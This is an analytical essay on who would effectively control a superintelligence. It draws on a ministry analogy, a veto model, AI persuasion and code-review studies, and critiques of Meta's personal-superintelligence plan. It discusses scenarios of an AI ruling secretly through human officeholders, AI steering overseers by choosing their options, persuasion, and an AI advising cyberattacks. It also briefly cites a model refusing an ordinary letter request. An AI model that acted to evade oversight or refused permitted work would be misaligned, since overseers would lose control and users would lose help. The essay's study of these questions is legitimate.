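# Who would be in charge if superintelligence were a public service

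## What it means to control a superintelligence

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the word with his book *Superintelligence* (2014), but the idea is almost as old as the electronic computer. The breadth of ability is essential to the definition. A pocket calculator already beats everyone at arithmetic, and *Superintelligence 15*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, counts it as a narrow superintelligence for that reason. A calculator raises no concerns about who governs, but people would want to know who was in charge of a system that outdid the best people at science, strategy, engineering and persuasion together.

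Some people who expect superintelligence want to offer it to everyone as a service, much as a utility company supplies electricity. Others expect a company, a government or a small elite to keep it for itself. They disagree about who will have access, but deciding that doesn't determine who is in charge. People can use a system without having any right to command it, and even if they do command it, it may not do what they want.

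### Access, nominal control and effective control

In a ministry of transport, any citizen may apply for a driving licence, so citizens have access. Only the minister may give the officials orders, overrule them or close one of their offices. Nominal control is a formal right of this kind: to give a system orders, limit access to it or switch it off. It doesn't guarantee that the minister decides what happens on the roads, because her officials know the files, write the briefing papers, choose which options reach her and carry out whichever one she signs. A minister who came into office wanting railways may find after three years that the department has mostly built roads, even though nobody refused her an order and each decision looked sensible at the time.

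Effective control is the extent to which outcomes would differ if the people in charge wanted something different. One way to test for it is to imagine replacing a minister with one who has the opposite wishes, while everything else stays the same. If the department would build the same roads under either minister, the original minister has no effective control over road-building, whatever her formal powers. Most real cases fall between full control and none, and a minister may have considerable control over fares but no influence on maintenance.

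On this definition, someone can get what they want without having control. For example, a minister may happen to want exactly what her officials would have done anyway. A weak minister's officials aren't necessarily in charge either, because courts, budgets or the policies of neighbouring countries may determine the outcome, and no one in the ministry may be able to change it.

In one respect, the comparison with a ministry overstates how well people could control a superintelligence. Auditors, journalists and outside experts can check a ministry because they are about as clever as the people who work there, and if one of these checks fails, another may still hold. With a superintelligence, all of these checks would weaken together because it would be cleverer than everyone doing the checking.

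### Two rival claims

One common view is that whoever holds superintelligence would rule the world. The holder would have better plans, weapons and inventions than anyone else, and might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals together. On this view, deciding who gets access means deciding who rules. The rival view is that the superintelligence itself would rule, regardless of who had access, because the people giving it orders would depend on it to tell them what was happening and what they could do about it. The disagreement is over whether nominal control of a superintelligence brings effective control.

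In a BBC radio talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1951) questioned the common belief that nobody can make a machine think for them. Towards the end, he supposed for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible. He concluded that they would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage, but he did not explain in detail how this would happen.

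In another talk that year, Turing considered the obvious remedy of keeping the machines "in a subservient position" by turning off the power at strategic moments (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). He didn't promise that this would work, and added that even if it did, the human species ought to feel greatly humbled. The off switch is the plainest form of nominal control. Its value depends on somebody recognising the strategic moment and still being willing to do without whatever the machine provides.

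The statistician I. J. Good (1966, often cited as 1965) supplied the mechanism that Turing had left out. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. This process is now called recursive self-improvement. Good thought the explosion would follow "unquestionably", which is too strong. If the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the machines' ability to find them, the process slows down.

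Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". A Gizmodo excerpt from James Barrat's book at one point ends the quotation just before that condition, which makes it read as a plain promise. The condition is rather strange, because it has the machine explain to its owners how to control it. This is a little like a minister asking her department to design its own inspection. The advice might be excellent, but she would have trouble telling whether it was.

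The two claims can be hard to tell apart in a particular case. The essay *So you've taken over the world* imagines the head of an AI project a few weeks ahead of its competitors. The leader launches cyber attacks to cripple the competitors' research, on the advice of a superhuman strategic AI and because of an estimated 25% chance that everyone will otherwise die. The project's systems then steer public debate for some months while the project builds enough robots to control the world in practice. A human now heads the project that controls the world, which seems to support the first claim. Yet the leader "didn't exactly ask for this", and took the decisive step on the machine's advice. Applying the test means asking what would have happened if the leader had wanted to stop. If the systems would have stood down, the leader had effective control and used it terribly. If they would have found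 another argument that led to the same attacks, the leader was closer to the minister who signs.

### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

How much say people have over what a superintelligence does might depend on what type of system it is. Bostrom distinguished four types. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out one high-level command and then waits for the next. A sovereign acts independently in the world to pursue a standing aim that may take decades to achieve. A tool has no aims of its own. The usual example is a route planner, which lists the roads from one town to another but doesn't drive the car.

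Bostrom was not sure that building an oracle or a tool, and leaving the decisions to people, was the cautious choice. *Superintelligence 15* summarises his chapter as saying that each type of system could more or less do the work of the others, so they differ mainly in how people try to control them. Someone with a good oracle, for example, can ask it for the blueprint of a genie. A genie is also not very different from a sovereign, since a command such as "end poverty in this country" would take it years to carry out and require thousands of choices that nobody had specified. Even an oracle that works exactly as intended can do great harm if the wrong person is asking the questions.

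Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued that even an oracle, a machine that only answers questions, needs goals in order to decide how to think. To answer a hard question, it must pick a few useful lines of thought out of an enormous number of useless ones, gather knowledge, and perhaps improve its own program. All of this is purposeful work, even if the only visible result is a sentence on a screen. People still disagree about whether those goals would ever lead the machine to take actions beyond answering.

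Bostrom also considered a preview, in which a genie or sovereign describes what it is about to do and waits for consent. The notes point out that the future is large and a description has to be short, so the system must choose what to mention. If it has misunderstood what people value, it may leave out a detail that would have horrified them, without intending to deceive anyone. Consent also takes time. A daily check-in would cause little delay, but having a person understand every internal decision would make the system extremely slow, and rivals who supervised their systems less would gain an advantage. That pressure would exist even if no machine tried to escape supervision.

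### Alignment with whom

Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what some person or group wants or values. The term means little unless it is clear whose wants or values are meant. User alignment means pursuing the goals of whoever is using the system, while value alignment means pursuing what is good for people in general, regardless of who gives the orders.

For most requests, a system can be aligned with both its user and everyone else. It can help someone with a tax return without harming anyone. The two kinds of alignment conflict when the user wants something bad. If a user asks for a blackmail campaign, a system that plans it well is aligned with the user but badly misaligned with everyone else. Refusing or warning the victim would fail the user but do right by people in general. A system can also fail on both counts, for instance by botching the tax return in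 a way that corrupts public records.

Clay Farris Naff, a science and religion writer, took up the point in a comment below the reading-group notes. He imagined a narcissistic and aggressive man in charge of a superintelligent oracle or genie, and said history offers plenty of examples of what would follow. He concluded that there is a case for giving the system some autonomy, such as the ability to refuse a genocidal command. Hardly anyone would regret such a refusal, but it moves effective control from a person to a machine. The more reliably a system does what is good regardless of who commands it, the less the outcome depends on what the commander wants, and by the ministerial test that is a loss of control.

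Naff also complained that those who talk of "human values" overlook how much people differ in culture and ideology. Value alignment therefore requires someone to decide what counts as good for people in general. Developers who decide this when they train a system have a kind of control over everyone who later lives with it, and they may be unable to reverse the decision.

### AI in late 2026

AI has recently advanced very fast in the fields where progress is easiest to measure. In December 2024, models had just begun to master the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for school students. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems that each carry a $1 million prize. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026),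 OpenAI reportedly used 10,000 AI agents (systems that pursue a goal over many steps and act through tools). Many people find the result credible, but the dispute over who deserves credit continues. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that intelligence is no longer what keeps models from greatly surpassing humanity in every field, and that the remaining obstacles are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" (Raj, *Superintelligence is arriving*, 2026). Wang runs a laboratory that is trying to build superintelligence, and his evidence comes largely from mathematics and coding, where a computer can often check the answer.

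On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had made with an internal version of Claude, the company's model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check an argument step by step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a day later, after running several independent checkers, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified that the code states the right theorem and proves it. One team has since compressed the proof to some 76,000 lines (Datta, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, 2026). The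 Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that nobody yet fully understands the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" but expected that reaching a rigorous human understanding would be arduous. The institute has not decided whether to award the prize, and its rules require publication and at least two years of scrutiny first.

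International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account of the work. He says he directed the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. He chose the problem, and he could trust the answer without following all of it because Lean could check it. A cabinet that received an equally opaque plan for the economy would have no comparable way to check it.

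Nobody has yet built a system that experts agree is a superintelligence. Such a system would exceed the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, and proving one theorem falls well short of that. Most of what people can say about who would control a superintelligence therefore consists of arguments and scenarios. The firmest evidence comes from how companies have handled the weaker systems they already have.

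## The argument that superintelligence rules even when people are nominally in charge

Mitchell Porter, a regular contributor to the discussion site LessWrong, thinks that a superintelligence would rule the world no matter who was nominally in charge. He argued this in a comment on YonatanK's post *$500 bounty for engagement on asymmetric AI risk* (2025). YonatanK worried that a small group with AI that did whatever they wanted might deliberately wipe out everyone else. Porter replied that any group that took over the world this way would probably end up under the control of its own tools. He gave no odds of human extinction, but he considered the loss of human power "all but certain".

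Porter has no job in AI research and opens his comment by saying so. His argument doesn't depend on inside knowledge, though, and anyone can check its steps. He didn't number them, but they amount to this:

1. Somebody will build a superintelligence, and it will become part of whatever governs the world.
2. Even if people hold the offices, the AI will do nearly all of the thinking behind each decision.
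3. Whoever does nearly all of the thinking behind decisions does nearly all of the ruling.
4. Therefore, the superintelligence will rule, whoever holds the offices.

People who expect a worldwide ban to hold can reject the first premise. Porter doubts that anyone can stop the race in time. He also doubts that a ruling group could settle for an AI just short of superintelligence, because an AI agent with its own goals would gain from creating something more capable.

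The second premise follows almost directly from the definition of superintelligence. A government that insists on doing its own thinking will make worse plans and take longer to make them, though it could still choose to work that way.

The third premise is crucial because it connects who does the work to who has the power. Porter's only support for it is that "the vast majority of the cognition behind decision-making will be AI cognition". If the premise is false, people could still be in charge of a superintelligence that did all of the world's thinking.

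Porter doesn't expect the change of ruler to be obvious. In another comment, he reviewed a story in which an AI takes over and then announces it to everyone on Earth, which he found unrealistic. He thought an AI with such crude influence over events would "rule secretly through human beings", and that the new regime might look like a world government of elite consensus. Presidents and cabinets would then still exist, so their survival isn't evidence against him. The relevant test is whether anything would turn out differently if the presidents wanted something else.

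### Why thinking is not the same as deciding

A thermostat does all the computing involved in heating a house. It measures the temperature, compares it with the setting and switches the boiler on or off. The owner still has full effective control, because the house gets warmer when she turns the dial from 18 to 22 degrees.

Human institutions often work in a similar way. An airline's directors can't design an engine, and few could land a plane, but they can decide to stop flying to Lisbon. Ministers direct epidemiologists and engineers whose work they couldn't do themselves. So the third premise is false as Porter words it, because the share of the thinking someone does is a poor measure of their power.

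However, the thermostat is unusually easy to control. Its owner can express everything she wants from it as one number, and she can feel within the hour whether she got it. She also doesn't rely on the thermostat to learn which temperatures are possible or what each would cost. A government can't express what it wants as one number, and many of its decisions take decades to show their effects. The airline's directors are in between. They depend on their managers for most of what they know, but they can also read audited accounts, watch competitors and hire new managers. A board that relied on a superintelligence might get its accounts, its analysis of competitors and its shortlist of new managers from the same system.

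The best reply on Porter's behalf is therefore that the AI, besides carrying out decisions, would choose which options reached the people in charge and describe what each would lead to. A person who picks one of three plans does make a decision, but only after whoever drew up the plans has ruled out thousands of others.

### What a veto is worth

Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal worked out how much power this gives in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). In their model, an agenda setter makes one take-it-or-leave-it proposal, and a veto by the other side leaves the status quo in place. Local budget referendums often work this way. Officials propose a level of spending, and voters accept or reject it.

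Suppose the minister of transport wants no new motorways, but her department wants to build 800 kilometres. An old contract commits the country to 1,000 kilometres unless she signs something else. On a scale of hundreds of kilometres, her ideal point is 0, the department's is 8, and the status quo is 10. The minister judges plans only by their distance from 0, so she will sign anything between −10 and 10 (a negative number means tearing up existing road). The department proposes 8, and she signs because 8 is closer to 0 than 10 is. She gets 800 kilometres of motorway she didn't want, even though nobody lied to her or disobeyed her and she could have refused.

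If the department's ideal and the status quo are on the same side of the minister's ideal, the outcome is whichever of the two is closer to hers. The table below keeps the department's ideal at 8 and changes only the status quo. It assumes she signs if a plan is exactly as bad as refusing.

| Status quo if she refuses | Plans she will sign | What the department proposes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 to 2 | 2 |
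| 5 | −5 to 5 | 5 |
| 8 | −8 to 8 | 8 |
| 10 | −10 to 10 | 8 |
| 100 | −100 to 100 | 8 |

The minister has the same legal powers in every row. When she would lose little by refusing, the department has to offer something close to what she wants. The more she would lose by refusing, the further the offers get from what she wants, until the department can propose exactly what it likes.

If a superintelligence sets the agenda, the status quo is whatever happens when people reject its plan and manage without it. In the first year, they could probably return to their old methods without much trouble. After ten years, there may be nobody who knows how to run the electricity grid by hand, and rival countries will still be using their own AI systems. People would keep the right to refuse, and perhaps the off switch, but accepting almost any plan would be better for them than using either. People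 could also lose influence over whole institutions through the same dependence, even if every AI system obeyed its user.

The model can also measure effective control. Suppose the status quo stays at 10 and the department's ideal at 8, but a new minister wants to tear up 600 kilometres of road. Her ideal is −6, which is 14 points from the department's plan and 16 from the status quo. She hates the plan but signs it because the status quo is even further from what she wants. Every minister whose ideal is 9 or lower will sign the same plan, so within that range it makes no difference who is minister.

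If the department's ideal is 0, just like the minister's, it proposes 0 and she loses nothing. Whether she is in control depends on why their ideals match. If the department just happens to dislike motorways, it would also propose 0 to a new minister who wanted 400 kilometres, an ideal of 4, and she would sign because 0 is closer to 4 than 10 is. But if the department takes its aim from whoever is minister, it would propose the 400 kilometres the new minister wants. The minister then has full effective control, even if the department does all of the thinking.

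An AI with perfect user alignment would be a setter of this second type. It would reliably want whatever its user wants, so it could do any share of the thinking and the user would still get her way. The model therefore doesn't support Porter's claim that anyone who achieves world domination through AI is likely to end up dominated by it, "no matter how good their theory of AI user-alignment is". To defend the claim, Porter would have to show that user alignment can never be that good, or that the user's wishes won't remain her own.

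The model probably understates the minister's power in one way, because a real minister can send a plan back or ask someone else for another. If she had a second department with an ideal of −8, the two would compete for her signature and their offers would move towards 0. But she would gain nothing by consulting two copies of the same AI, since both would offer 8.

In other ways, the model's assumptions favor her. It assumes that she knows exactly where the plan and the status quo lie. An adviser that also described them could present an 8 as a 1, or make a tolerable status quo sound like a disaster. The model also treats her ideal point as fixed, though enough conversations with the adviser might move it.

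### How persuasive AI already is

Porter expects a ruling AI to be so persuasive that it could get everyone to consent even to a mistaken plan. No existing system comes close to that, but there is now good evidence that AI can be more persuasive than highly skilled human persuaders.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI systems raised it by another 4.6 points.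 Professional canvassers raised it by 6.9 points more than the control, which was 5.9 points less than the AI. The humans had an incentive to try hard, because the best of them could win £1,000. The debaters had also chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

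The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much information it can deliver. In the contest with the debaters, its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Hackenburg and colleagues then brought back 43 of the debaters and let them practise against the AI. The debaters still lost by 4.1 points, but when the researchers slowed the AI and shortened its messages to match the humans', the two sides tied.

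A minister could copy this by limiting her AI adviser to one short memo a day. The adviser would still be as persuasive as a champion debater who had trained for the occasion, and she would lose much of the information that made the AI worth consulting.

Worryingly, accuracy seemed to matter little. Conversations with more checkable claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Participants could hardly tell when they were being misled, and the share of false claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with their sense that the other side had made things up.

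These results do not establish Porter's conclusion. The researchers told the AI systems to persuade, so the experiments are not evidence that AI would push its own aims. The participants were also paid strangers, and the effects mostly wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations. But a minister would talk to her adviser every day, and it is unknown whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

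The researchers also considered disputes in which both sides had equally good AI. They thought the companies supplying it could then tilt the result by deciding which positions their systems would argue for. In that case, neither the users nor the AI would be in charge.

People sometimes defer to a machine even when it isn't trying to persuade them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%. The bad advice also misled more experienced radiologists, though to a lesser extent. The same paper reports a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua, who found that recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters with a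 deliberately imperfect one. Good advice can apparently make people worse at noticing bad advice, which would be a serious weakness in anyone whose job was to veto a superintelligence's occasional terrible plans.

### How much people can check

Even reviewers with perfect judgement have limited time. Suppose an organisation's AI makes 10,000 decisions a day, and 20 reviewers check them. If each check takes 10 minutes, one reviewer can do 48 in an eight-hour day, so the team can do 960, or 9.6% of the total. If the AI's output grows tenfold and the team stays the same size, the share drops to about 1%. Checking everything would then take more than 2,000 reviewers. The original 20 could look at every decision only if they spent less than six seconds on each.

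Reviewers can detect common faults by checking a sample of decisions. If one decision in a hundred is faulty, a random sample of 960 will contain nine or ten faulty ones, and the team will soon realise that there is a problem. Sampling is much worse at catching rare disasters. A single catastrophic decision among the 10,000 has only a 9.6% chance of being in the sample. The team could review the most important decisions first, but somebody has to identify them, and the AI is the obvious candidate for that job.

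Ministers don't check individual driving licences either. They set the rules and look at the results, as the thermostat's owner does. This can work well if the results are easy to understand and arrive before any damage becomes permanent.

Software companies are already struggling to review what AI produces. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a set of proposed changes that a colleague usually checks before they become part of the product. By April 2026, the average developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and about 90% of them carried the company's AI label.

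The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The managers gave up none of their formal powers, but their reviewers couldn't keep up, and the company sent more and more of the work through without human review.

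This may have done no harm. He and colleagues found that developers later reversed about the same share of changes as before, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They warn that this measure can miss hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The exact size of the effect is also uncertain, because the company was unusually enthusiastic about AI and did not limit spending on the tools, and developers chose when to start using them. The study does not measure whether the company ended up with different software from what its managers wanted, so it is hard to say whether the managers lost any effective control or just stopped doing a chore.

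Using AI to review code doesn't clearly solve the problem. The survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) provides no evidence that AI removes the difficulty of reviewing so much code. But the survey can't establish cause and effect, and interviews suggest that teams may adopt AI review because their pull requests are piling up. About 79% of respondents used AI to understand the changes they were reviewing or to guide their review, which puts them in the minister's position when she asks the department to explain its own plan. However, about 89% said they verify whether AI comments on the pull requests they review are valid.

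On average, people and AI together make worse decisions than the better of the two would alone. The case for keeping people involved would be stronger if they made better ones. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. The combinations did 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better on its own.

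When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together did better than either alone (0.46), but when the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). In one of the experiments, the AI identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people with 55%. Together they reached 69%, slightly worse than the AI alone. With photographs of birds, people scored 81% and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine.

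Those experiments mostly used older types of AI, but experiments with generative AI show the same pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on such experiments. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (0.53) and worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35). The second figure comes from 171 of the 1,955 results, because few researchers had tested the AI by itself. The agents may also have made mistakes, and the authors' checks were small. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the analysis can't show that dividing the work was the reason.

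If this pattern continued up to superintelligence, human involvement would appear to reduce performance on every measure, and competition would push organisations to drop it. But these experiments score people and AI against a standard they share. When the task is to identify a bird in a photograph, for example, neither the person nor the AI has any interest in giving the wrong species. People mainly need a veto for cases in which the AI is competently pursuing something they don't want, and these experiments can't show how valuable a veto is in those cases.

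### The objection that intelligence is not power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the assumptions behind Porter's argument. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that people who fear superintelligence confuse intelligence with power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Human brains have barely changed in thousands of years, yet people can now alter the planet's climate. That power comes from accumulated knowledge and technology, and AI adds to both. Comparing a superintelligence with an unaided human brain therefore leaves out most of what makes people powerful.

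Narayanan and Kapoor also think few real-world tasks resemble chess, which computers play far better than people. In many fields, chance limits how well anyone can do, and they believe skilled people are already close to the limit. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

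Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an AI system can do little until someone gives it access to anything important. A hospital has to let it into the wards, and regulators and insurers have a say. Institutions adopt new technology slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy, which leaves plenty of time to limit what it may do. They expect people to spend more and more of their work directing and supervising AI, much as factory workers went from making things by hand to running machines.

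If they are right, doing the thinking does not by itself give an AI power, and the overwhelming superintelligence in Porter's first premise may never exist. They are certainly right about chess, which Porter uses to argue that defence against a superintelligence is impossible, because the best human players have no chance against the best programs. But chess players start with equal pieces, whereas people would start with all the courts, armies and power stations.

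But an adviser doesn't need any of those things. The officials in the transport ministry have no right to sign a plan, but they get their motorways built through a minister who does. A superintelligence could affect the world the same way, through people who already have power and follow its advice. Giving those people better tools wouldn't help if they used the tools to carry out its plans.

The persuasion experiments also count against the idea that skilled people are already near the limit of persuasion, at least in changing opinions in a text chat. They don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about getting people to act against their own interests, because giving up part of a £1 bonus for a children's charity is a very mild test of that.

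Adoption was fast at the company that He and colleagues studied, where the share of pull requests labelled as AI rose from almost zero to about 90% in under a year. People there reviewed more pull requests than before, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that human work will shift towards supervising AI. But the total number of pull requests grew faster, so a larger share went through with no human review. Still, this was one enthusiastic company in a field where people can undo most mistakes. Adoption in hospitals and nuclear power stations may well be as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

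In the agenda-setter model, the two sides disagree about the status quo. Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to adopt AI slowly enough that refusing its proposals will remain practical. Porter thinks any arrangement short of superintelligence is unstable, because somebody will always go further and those who refuse will fall behind. Both could be right about different places. A hospital that keeps enough trained staff to manage without its AI for a month can turn down a bad plan, while one that has dismissed those staff has the same right to refuse but will probably accept the plan.

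## Meta's plan to give everyone a personal superintelligence

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, proposes giving each person a superintelligence that works for them. He sets out the plan in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, a 6,500-word essay from 10 August 2026. He expects billions of people with such agents to keep each other in check, and he thinks this would be safer than trying to build a single AI that is good to everybody. Similarly, a minister is harder to control if she can ask a second department for a plan instead of having to accept the first one's.

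Zuckerberg had described the product a year earlier in a short letter, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025). He contrasted it with the aims of unnamed rivals, who he said would automate all valuable work and leave humanity to live "on a dole of its output". The letter had little about safety beyond a promise to be rigorous and to be careful about which models Meta made open. In the 2026 essay, wide distribution is the main safety measure.

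### What Meta would offer

Each user would get an agent that works day and night on their health, finances, career, relationships and household. Zuckerberg says that his own agent monitors his sleep, gives him feedback while he trains, and plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter. Billions of people would get a free version. Anyone who wanted more compute, the processing power that AI runs on, would bid for it in an auction. He says the auction would guarantee the lowest possible price and send capacity to whatever people collectively find most valuable. The marketing news site PPC Land notes that he doesn't specify how it would work.

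The agent would also have a private mode, similar to WhatsApp's encrypted messaging, in which not even Meta could see a user's information. Meta would resume releasing some open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta released the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer, with the essay and promised a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model met them. Zuckerberg acknowledges that Meta is a founder-controlled company, so his votes decide whether these directors keep their seats.

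Zuckerberg uses "alignment" to mean alignment with the user. He wants agents to share "a person's goals and values, not our company's", within legal and safety limits. He contrasts this with a leading model that refused to help draft a letter to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardized testing was unethical. That refusal sounds silly, and most people would side with the user. But someone still has to set the safety limits, and Meta would set them for the agents it hosts. It would still apply its own values to dangerous requests, such as one for a nerve agent, even if it kept them out of letters about school tests.

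### A superintelligent lawyer for everyone

Zuckerberg argues that a person who was alone in having a superintelligent lawyer could win cases they deserved to lose. If everyone had one, he thinks, justice would be fairer and more efficient than it is today, when one side often has more skill and money than the other. He makes the same argument about cybersecurity and business. One person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, they would use it to find and repair the weaknesses in their own systems.

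Zuckerberg's examples rest on an argument that people want incompatible things, so any single superintelligence would have to put some people's values above others'. He concludes that a single benevolent superintelligence can't exist, and that safety has to come from competing interests. The premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A good judge disappoints about half of the people who come before her, but that doesn't make her malevolent.

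The lawyer example also leaves out the judge. Two equally good lawyers produce a fair result because neither of them controls the judge or wrote the rules, and because bailiffs will enforce the decision. Whether equal tools bring balance also depends on what the tools do. In cybersecurity, defenders might win in the end if AI can prove most of the world's code secure, as Zuckerberg expects. An engineered virus is harder to counter, because one person can release it, while a vaccine has to reach billions of people. Zuckerberg proposes to control dangerous materials, speed up medical research, and change the strategy if harmful examples begin to appear.

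Casey Newton, a technology journalist, finds this inadequate. In Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, he complains that Zuckerberg never explains how his framework would handle a harm that people can't learn from and correct, such as an engineered pandemic. Newton compares superintelligence to the dragons in a television series, whose owners never thought of making everyone safer by handing a dragon to each individual. (He discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, one of Meta's rivals.)

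Zuckerberg wouldn't distribute power equally either. He wants the police and the military to have more compute than the people they guard against, and sometimes better models. Developers would give the government unfinished versions of new models, and the government might be able to use the most advanced systems before the public. Democracies already treat weapons this way, and it may well be sensible. But the balance of power would then depend on courts and elections restraining the government, as it does today, and personal agents would matter less.

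Zuckerberg thinks "the most dangerous scenario" is a developer training powerful models and keeping them for itself. In his view, however responsible its reasons sounded, that developer would be on the way to a single superintelligence that no other system could check. This is the first of the rival claims about superintelligence, that whoever holds it would rule, and Zuckerberg's remedy is to give it to everyone.

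Newton's most serious charge is that Zuckerberg has redefined AI safety as a matter of who gets power, when the more urgent problem is whether anyone can control the systems. That is a little unfair, because Zuckerberg's essay has a section on controlling them. The essay also includes a number that creates a problem for the rest of the plan.

### What a majority of compute is worth

Zuckerberg grants that once AI can improve itself, any developer that doesn't devote a good deal of compute to self-improvement will fall behind, and that a self-improving system might learn to get at least 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of electricity. Such a system could have more intelligence than everyone else combined while using a fraction of the world's compute. He responds that people must direct "the significant majority of intelligence". He wants Meta and like-minded companies to build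 enough compute to stay competitive at self-improvement while still committing the significant majority of it to people's own goals.

The first of these commitments is about intelligence and the second is about compute, and a system's share of one can very quickly diverge from its share of the other. Let *s* be the self-improving system's share of all compute, and let *e* be how many times as much intelligence it gets from each unit of compute as everyone else does. The system's total intelligence is then *es*, and everyone else's is 1 − *s*. The system has more intelligence than the rest of the world combined when *es* is greater than 1 − *s*, or equivalently when *s* is greater than 1/(1 + *e*).

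| Efficiency advantage (*e*) | Share of compute at which the system draws level | System's weight against everyone else's if it has 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 to 4 |
| 4 | 20% | 1 to 1 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 2.5 to 1 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 25 to 1 |

If people held 80% of the world's compute, the system would still outweigh them 25 to 1 in intelligence, using Zuckerberg's own figure of 100. To keep a 4 to 1 advantage, people would have to limit the system to about a quarter of 1% of the world's compute, which is hardly enough to "remain competitive".

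But if the system's discoveries also go into the personal agents, both sides get 100 times as much from each gigawatt, and people keep their 4 to 1 advantage. The plan therefore depends on how quickly the gains spread. If the system doubled its efficiency every month (an invented rate) and everyone else got each improvement two months late, it would always be four times as efficient, and 20% of the compute would be enough to draw level. With a three-month delay, the same 20% would put it ahead by 2 to 1.

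Zuckerberg gives a good reason to expect delays. He writes that AI is probably the most competitive industry in history and that even a two-month advantage is "incredibly valuable". A company that found a way to get twice as much from its data centres would lose a large advantage by telling its competitors. It could share the gain with its own users, but it would often reach the next improvement sooner by using the new method for research first. Releasing open-weight models wouldn't close the gap, since they tend to trail the strongest closed ones.

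This calculation is a big simplification. Nobody knows whether intelligence adds up this way, and people would still own the power stations and the armies, so a system with 25 times everyone else's effective compute wouldn't automatically win. But the people's share is spread across billions of users who are mostly asking about recipes and tax returns. They would have to notice a threat and work together against it before their share could act as a counterweight, while a single system wouldn't need to coordinate with anyone.

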